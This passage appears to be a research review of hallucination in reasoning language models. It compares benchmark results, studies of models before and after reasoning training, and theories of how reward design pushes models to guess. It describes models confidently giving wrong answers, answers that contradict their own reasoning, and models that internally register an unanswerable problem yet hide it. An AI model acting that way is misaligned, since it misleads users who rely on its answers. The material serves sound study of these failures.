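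| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55%* | 22%* | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46%* | 20%* | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37%* | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22%* | 64% | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24%* | 73% | 43 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro provide the clearest evidence that a developer can reduce a model's guessing without reducing its knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points from the first model to the second. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 39% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently abstained on many of the questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, while still answering nearly all of those that Gemini 3 Pro got right.

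xAI's models changed even more. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in late 2025. By April 2026, the leaderboard for the test by Jackson and colleagues showed a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate of any model, 17%. An earlier version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 22%, so the rate can shift noticeably even between updates of the same model.

Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction for part of 2026. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its net score still improved by 7 points. Claude Fable 5, from a more expensive line of models, had set a record in June, which Artificial Analysis (2026) credited to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

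The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, released in September, was similar to the change from o1 to o3 but much smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and that its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The shares of right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed the same. Fable 5.1 was slightly worse for users if a wrong answer harms them more than a right one helps.

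The scores for Fable models include some answers from Opus models, because Anthropic passes requests that its safety filters flag to an Opus model. On AA-Omniscience, this happened for 9% of the questions put to Fable 5. The Opus models abstained more readily, so this may have slightly lowered Fable 5's measured hallucination rate.

### The standings in late 2026

In the newest scores, from version 1.1 of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 on the earlier version. Version 1.1 is harder, so the rise to 67 probably understates the improvement.

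Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know much, but the rate limits how often it can be wrong. If a model gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, it can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions, about a third of the share that Fable 5.2 gets wrong.

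The two Gemini models' low hallucination rate comes with fewer right answers. Neither model was in the top three for net score, and the third-place score was 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, they therefore got at most about two thirds of the questions right, at least a dozen points fewer than Fable 5.2. Gemini might suit a lawyer who has no time to check answers, though one looking for a lead to check might prefer Fable 5.2.

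There is little sign that publishing some of the questions gave models an advantage. Developers could raise these scores by training on the public questions, but across the 86 models tested when version 1.1 was introduced, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones.

### What a test without search leaves out

GPT-5.5's 86% was measured without search, so it is not a reliable forecast of errors in ChatGPT, which has browsing on by default and can look up many of the facts the model fails to recall. The same applies to the other companies' models when users let them search.

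The results still matter because many requests from software developers do not use browsing, as OpenAI noted when it released GPT-5. The company trained its models to hallucinate less in those cases too. The results also matter because a model that can search may not do so when it has high confidence in a wrong answer.

Testing a model without search cannot measure how often it will be wrong with search. Tests with search can also hide how readily the model guesses when a search finds nothing.

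### A trend or a choice about guessing

Results since April 2025 do not show a steady rise in hallucination among reasoning models. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues, the best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026. By September, the best score on the test's leaderboard was 44, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Over the same period, the models' tendency to guess went up and down. The rate for OpenAI's flagships rose from 81% to 92%, then fell to 51%. Google's fell from 88% to 50%, while the rate for Anthropic's Opus models rose from 36% to 50%.

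Models' knowledge has improved fairly steadily, which leaves fewer questions they could get wrong. How often they guess on the remaining questions varies widely between companies and can change sharply from one release to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both reduced guessing without losing accuracy, so a reasoning model can be knowledgeable without guessing often.

Developers can change a model's hallucination rate, and in that sense the rate is a choice. It is harder to establish whether each developer chose the rate its model got, because a test score records only how the model behaved. OpenAI wrote that it did not understand the cause of o3's results, which suggests that the rise was a side effect of training for something else.

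The comparisons also don't show what caused the change. Successive commercial models differ in many ways besides reasoning training, including size and training text, and their developers publish few details. Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires pairs of models that are otherwise alike.

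## Open models before and after reasoning training

Open models allow cleaner comparisons than OpenAI's because developers sometimes release both a reasoning model and the model they built it from. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI reported the rise in o3's hallucination rate, two research groups tested such pairs, asking both models in each pair the same questions. The groups reached conflicting conclusions, even about one pair they had both tested.

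### Three ways to train a reasoning model

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts released models by how their developers trained them to reason. The two methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written examples, in this case long chains of thought. When the examples come from a stronger model, this is called distillation. Some developers use only one method, but flagship models such as DeepSeek-R1 usually get fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning.

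The researchers tested the models without search on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier trivia set. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, graded the answers. The table lists each comparison model's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's.

| Training | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
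| Both methods | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both methods | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both methods | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
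| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
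| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone lost between 6 and 30 points on TriviaQA. The five trained with fine-tuning alone had mixed results on individual tests, but each model's average across the two fell. Yao and colleagues concluded that using both methods tends to reduce hallucination and that using either alone tends to increase it.

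The pattern is consistent, but the comparisons behind the improvements are weaker than they look. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with the model its developer started from. It gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA but only 0.6 on SimpleQA, a difference of about 26 questions that could be chance. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, but the researchers compared it with the finished chat model because the base version was too expensive to run. The Qwen3-32B row compares the same weights with reasoning switched off and on, so it measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training.

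The three groups of models also came from different developers, who used different data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this because they could not afford to train models themselves. Reinforcement learning can improve recall rather than damage it, as Ma and Hewitt found when they trained on trivia instead of mathematics.

### Loops and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues also looked for patterns in the chains of thought that preceded wrong answers. One pattern, which they call flaw repetition, occurs when a model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea. DeepMath-Zero, for example, kept repeating an invented line when asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, and it never gave an answer.

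In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer departs from the reasoning. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought and then answered Fred Hager. (The band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names are wrong, although the paper lists Keppard as the correct answer.)

Qwen3-32B was used to check wrong answers for these behaviours. On SimpleQA, 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed flaw repetition and 4.6% had mismatches. The rates for GLM-4-Z1-32B, trained with both methods, were 5.6% and 1.0%. A distilled Qwen model showed flaw repetition in 9.7% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA, but had few mismatches on either.

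These two behaviours help explain why the recipes differ, but not why most errors occur. More than three quarters of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA showed neither behaviour. A model that loops until it runs out of space gives no answer, which lowers its accuracy without giving the user a false one.

### Measuring the models' confidence

A model's uncertainty is useful if it is less consistent on questions it gets wrong. To measure this, Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the most common answer. The share of the ten responses that agreed with it served as the model's confidence. If eight of ten responses agree, a well-calibrated model should be right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

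ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where each group b contains n_b questions with similar confidence, out of n questions in total. A lower figure is better.

The error fell from 0.146 for GLM-4-32B-Base to 0.120 for its reasoning version. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ended at 0.127, only 0.007 above the GLM reasoning model, so the evidence for a difference between recipes rests on only four changes in error.

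The researchers also tried to read uncertainty from the models' internal activations. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations at the end of a question whether the model would answer correctly. They report that the probe became less accurate after incomplete training, and conclude that the models had lost information about their own uncertainty.

The published numbers do not support this conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a mistake in the table. For instance, the probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is listed as 15.5% accurate. That model got 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that always predicted the model would answer incorrectly would have been about 84.5% accurate.

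Changes in the models' weights suggest that training didn't simply overwrite their knowledge. If it had, the models whose weights changed most should have lost the most accuracy. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed the most of the four models checked, yet its accuracy improved. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed the least, but it lost 20 points on TriviaQA, so it may still store many of the facts it no longer produces.

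### The opposite result for DeepSeek-R1

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used three other tests and found that reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated more. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. On both, a language model judges whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval's question-answering task, the model being tested has to pick the correct answer from two candidates. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers, so the hallucination rate is 100% minus each figure.

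| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8% | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.2% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7% | 33.5% | 26.9% |
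| QwQ-32B | 23.2% | 29.6% | 23.7% |

Li and Ng also report that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though they show Qwen2.5's results only in a chart. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

The HaluEval scores need particular caution because some of the measured hallucination may be a formatting problem. Choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, and even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, scored below 50%. Ignorance cannot explain scores below chance, so either the models systematically preferred the false answer, or many of their responses were incomplete or in a form that the grader could not match to either option.

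Some of the gap in the 7B comparison may also predate the reasoning training, because DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, not from the general-purpose model in the table.

To find out why R1 did worse, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most errors came from false steps in the reasoning. The next most common cause was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning, a mismatch that Yao and colleagues also described. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one. Li and Ng suspect that rewarding only the final answer caused these errors. Their sample left out the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so they could not use it to measure how often reasoning helped.

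### Why the two studies disagree

The studies largely agree about distilled models, which did worse in both. They disagree about DeepSeek-R1, but both compared it with DeepSeek-V3, so differences in training cannot explain the conflict. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the tests and in what each study counted.

SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions about familiar subjects. R1 could be better than V3 at recall and also more likely to arrive at a misconception through its reasoning.

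Yao and colleagues also reported only accuracy, so the 71.5% of SimpleQA questions that R1 did not get right could include both abstentions and errors. If R1 abstained less often than V3, it could have given more right answers and more wrong ones, as o3 did compared with o1. TruthfulQA does not count "I don't know" as untruthful, so a model that replaced abstentions with errors would score lower on TruthfulQA but have the same SimpleQA accuracy. A lower abstention rate would reconcile the results, but neither paper reports the abstention rates needed to confirm it.

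*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey that Yao co-wrote, still described the effect of complete training on hallucination as debated.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Zhao and colleagues did count wrong answers separately. In one experiment, they ran the same models with and without a chain of thought on 800 SimpleQA questions. This holds the weights constant, so it isolates the effect of reasoning before answering.

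| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

The result for Qwen3-8B, an open model, shows that accuracy can be misleading. Reasoning slightly lowered the model's accuracy but also cut the share of questions it answered wrongly by 47 points, because the model abstained on about two thirds of the questions instead of a fifth. When it did answer, it was still wrong about nine times in ten.

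The prompt mattered at least as much as the reasoning. The researchers had told most models, including the two Qwen models, to answer only if they were sure. Without that instruction, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to more than 90% of the questions even with reasoning on. Two studies could therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same open model just because they worded the prompt differently.

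Reasoning helped the Qwen models more on FRAMES, a set of questions that often combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Both models roughly doubled their accuracy, to 17% and 18%, while making fewer errors. Larger models can also gain on single facts. Calderon and colleagues found that a chain of thought improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. On SimpleQA, the small Qwen models probably had too little stored knowledge for reasoning to recover.

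### Questions that have no answer

A model can also hallucinate by answering a question that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or concern an unsolved problem. Others leave out essential information, such as asking for a dog's dose of medicine and giving the amount per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem, not only if it declined to answer.

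Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71% for Qwen2.5-32B to 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model built from it. The paper gives the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions than the models they came from.

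Developers made both these reasoning models by fine-tuning on written chains of thought, without reinforcement learning. The finding therefore fits Yao and colleagues' results for fine-tuning alone, but it is little evidence about models trained with both methods.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly with Tülu 3, an open model whose developer released a copy after each stage of training. The reinforcement-learning stage, which used mathematics and instructions with checkable results, lowered average abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. These declines are far smaller than those in the distilled models. But Tülu 3 received much less training of this kind than a full reasoning model gets, so the effect could be larger in such models.

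The chains of thought often contained doubts that the final answers left out. In one mathematics problem, s1.1 made up the missing information and gave a definite solution. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution without indicating it.

A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers checked it only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If it missed caveats more often in the reasoning models' answers, their true decline in abstention would be smaller than measured. Grading error could easily account for a few percentage points, but a drop of 20 or 28 points is harder to explain that way.

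Detecting that a mathematics problem lacks a number is also a different task from detecting a failure to recall a date, so the benchmark is good evidence of how readily a model abstains but not a substitute for SimpleQA.

### Longer thinking

Zhao and colleagues found no consistent gain in recall from additional reasoning in the tests of 14 models mentioned earlier. They varied the amount of reasoning with an effort setting or a length limit where a model had one. They made the open DeepSeek and Qwen models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop.

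OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the lower limit had often cut off their reasoning before it finished. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

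On SimpleQA, longer thinking raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. It lowered the share by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of these changes occurred because the models answered more or less often. For example, of the errors that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B avoided by thinking longer, 89% became abstentions and 11% became correct answers.

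GPT-OSS-20B's eventual wrong answer also appeared proportionally earlier in the chain of thought when reasoning effort was higher. It first appeared 46% of the way through on average at low effort and 17% at high effort, where it then kept recurring.

Zhao and colleagues also put a number on their argument that extra thinking cannot add information. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the information about the correct one that the model's weights contain. However long the model reasons, the chance that it fails to give the correct answer is at least

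1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If the model knows nothing about a birthday with 365 possible dates, I is zero and the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. A blind guess fails even more often, 364 times in 365. The formula counts abstentions as failures, so it limits accuracy and does not by itself predict hallucinations. But a model that can get at most 12% of such questions right and attempts 80% of them must answer at least 68% of them wrongly. More thinking therefore adds errors if it makes the model attempt more questions without supplying the missing facts.

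Asking a model the same question several times is a safer use of the extra computation. When the researchers took a majority vote over 15 responses, every model they tested made fewer errors than with a single response. Accuracy improved little for most models, and most of the avoided errors became abstentions.

Extra reasoning was more useful to GPT-5 mini when it could search. On a set of hard research questions, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more reasoning and a search tool, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed flat and the share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

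### What has dated

DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, s1.1 and the distilled models are early open reasoning models, and their scores are now out of date. A 93% hallucination rate for a 7B model from January 2025 is not evidence about the open models that companies use in late 2026. There appears to be no equally broad before-and-after comparison of the newer models, so it is unknown whether Yao and colleagues' ranking of training recipes still holds.

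The findings about abstention have held up better. Zhao and colleagues continued their experiments until March 2026, included GPT-5, and saw the same dependence on willingness to answer in old and new models. Researchers have also begun to run the controlled training that Yao and colleagues could not afford, at least on small open models. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found that the same starting model could end up honest or bluffing, depending on which behavior was rewarded.

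## Why training can reward guessing

OpenAI did not know why o3 gave more wrong answers than o1. Researchers have since proposed several causes and tested some of them. A few of these causes would produce errors in any language model, so they can explain a rise in errors from one reasoning model to another only if something changed between the two.

### The floor set by pretraining

Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model errs at least about twice as often as a classifier built from it. This bound depends on the classifier's threshold. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements the model could make.

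The classifier may accept some false statements. Half of its test consists of true statements from the training text, and the other half consists of false statements chosen at random. If there are |E| possible false statements, each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the classifier accepts only statements that the model generates with a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted false statements are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

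The classifier may also reject a true statement, typically a fact too rare for the model to have learned. Suppose such facts make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A model that imitates its training text will also generate low-probability statements roughly 30% of the time. Nearly all of these must be false, because each true one has a probability of at most 1/|E| and wrong birthdays outnumber right ones by 364 to one. These false statements therefore make up nearly 30% of the model's output, again about twice the classifier's 15% error rate.

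A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then no longer imitate its training text, and the correction term δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down.

For birthdays, the bound depends on the singleton rate sr, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Alan Turing showed that the share of one-offs in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If 20% of the birthday examples are one-offs, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. With N training examples and |E_c| wrong answers per question, the theorem gives, with at least 99% probability,

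err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The familiar figure of "at least 20%" applies approximately to very large training sets. If δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million. This minimum is also close to the lowest error rate a model with δ at zero can achieve, since the theorem describes an efficient algorithm with an error rate of roughly sr.

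Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of one-off facts grew. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models' probabilities less faithful to the training text and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, consistent with the δ term.

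Models also make errors about facts that are not one-offs. They have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. Their extreme example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. When those two words are "out of", the model has no information about whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

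The theorem's floor on the hallucination rate explains why a pretrained model makes things up, but the theorem does not cover anything developers do to the model afterwards. It also does not predict a higher rate for o3 than for o1, unless o3's pretraining was worse in some way that OpenAI has not described.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect a guess to score

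p − L(1 − p)

This is greater than zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). (Wei and colleagues' formula for scoring SimpleQA gives the same threshold, but uses p for the penalty.)

In the invented question about Harlan Voss, the model had narrowed the year he became clerk to three equally likely options, so a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

| Penalty L | A guess pays if its chance is above | Expected score of a one-in-three guess |
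|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.33 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.67 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.67 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is therefore better on every question with a finite list of possible answers, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

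Training can favor guessing even if the model works none of this out. Suppose it attempts the Voss question eight times during training, with one right guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. If only the right guess scores 1, the average score is 0.125. Subtracting that average gives the right guess +0.875 and every other attempt −0.125. The five guesses total +0.375 and the three abstentions −0.375, so the update makes guessing more likely even though four of the five guesses were wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess, the guesses would total −1.125 and the abstentions +1.125.

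If all eight attempts at a question fail, they all score the same and the question produces no update. The model therefore doesn't learn to abstain when a question is far beyond its knowledge, and it learns to guess because it occasionally gets other questions right.

The results for o3 fit this account. It abstained far less than o1 on PersonQA and, by the earlier estimate, got about 41% of the extra questions it answered right. Guessing with that accuracy raises the score when errors carry no penalty and lowers it when L is 1. But OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for either model, so this evidence is only circumstantial.

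### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of these incentives directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any other response earned 0. The prompts invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply could never earn a reward.

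The researchers then gave the models unanswerable questions, and all four refused fewer of them after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of mathematics word problems fell from 30% to 8%, and the largest falls exceeded 80% of the starting rate. One test problem gave the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers after one had been erased, but left out that the list began with 1. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

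In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create these by altering ordinary problems, for example by deleting a necessary condition. The table shows refusal rates after each version of the training. The last column gives accuracy on AMC 23, a set of answerable competition problems.

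| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | Unanswerable competition problems | Accuracy on AMC 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

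The smallest model barely changed when unanswerable questions made up 10% of its training problems, but at 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. For the other models, replacing 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. At 10%, accuracy fell by no more than five points on most of the answerable tests, but it fell further on AMC 23, which has only 40 problems.

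This is good evidence that rewards control a model's willingness to answer. Both versions used the same starting models, training method and most of the same problems. They differed in whether refusing could earn a reward, and in the examples needed to make that possible. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for abstaining and likewise found that a moderate reward could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance.

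It is weaker evidence about factual recall. Shi and colleagues take the improvement on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they measured accuracy only on mathematics and science problems, so the models might have learned to refuse almost any question that did not look like a normal mathematics problem. A 99% refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions would be much less impressive if the models also refused factual questions they could answer, such as what the capital of France is.

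The unanswerable problems were also imperfect. Two of the researchers inspected a sample and judged about 87% of o3-mini's alterations successful, but they agreed only moderately with each other. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded models for refusing problems they could have solved.

How much reinforcement learning reduces refusals is also uncertain. The models rarely refused even before this training, so their refusal rates could not fall much. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning lowered abstention in Tülu 3. On questions with missing context, however, the model's abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions.

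### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng argue that an outcome reward causes hallucinations even apart from its treatment of abstentions, partly because it makes training noisy. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly, and a correct answer produces an update of size G, the average update is pG and its variance is p(1 − p)G². The typical fluctuation, relative to the average, is then

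√((1 − p)/p)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the standard deviation of the reward divided by its average is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. The variance shrinks as the model's chance of being right approaches zero, so the claim of "extremely high" variance holds only relative to the average.

They add that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, which increases the risk of false statements. But according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, several studies found that basic versions of reinforcement learning narrow the range of a model's outputs, and some researchers attribute the training's gains to that narrowing.

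A model can also get stuck giving the same wrong answer, because it never earns a reward and training has no signal to correct it. But a model that always says "I don't know" gets stuck in the same way. Noise and missing signals can explain why training fails to fix a wrong answer, but not why it would replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

Li and Ng's stronger point is that an outcome reward favours every sentence in a successful attempt, including false intermediate steps. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) examined false steps in chains of thought that had led to wrong answers. A second model located the false step and, if it was a factual error, asked the original model about that fact in a separate question. The original model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of these errors.

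However, reasoning chains with false facts led to correct answers less often in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues. An outcome reward should therefore discourage false facts on average, even though it favours those that happen to appear in successful attempts.

Li and Ng penalized false reasoning steps directly. They trained a small model on mathematics problems and on questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. A checker compared each sentence of the reasoning with the passages. Training made a sentence more likely if the passages supported it and less likely if they contradicted it, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The resulting model did better than one trained on the same data with only an outcome reward, both at mathematics and at choosing the true answer from two candidates.

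That result shows that checking the steps helps, but not that a lack of such checks caused the higher hallucination rates of released reasoning models, which differ from this 7-billion-parameter model in many other ways.

### Longer reasoning and longer answers

OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims, which can put errors in more responses even if the share of false claims stays the same.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models made a higher share of false claims than their non-reasoning counterparts, which making more claims cannot explain by itself. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate averaged 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's averaged 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. The researchers suspect that developers focused on rewarding mathematics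 and programming and neglected factual accuracy.

They then trained a model to reason, using a different reward based on the share of claims that a web search supported, the number of supported claims, and whether the answer was better overall than the original model's. The hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 points, while the number of supported facts rose by 23%. So reinforcement learning and long chains of thought don't have to increase hallucination, and answers can become both more detailed and more accurate. The same claim-checking method produced both the reward and the final scores, which may have exaggerated the improvement, although the researchers used a faster implementation for training than for testing.

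All three parts of the reward mattered. When the researchers rewarded accuracy alone, the model learned to write short answers with little detail. Rewarding detail as well let a model raise its score with correct facts that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

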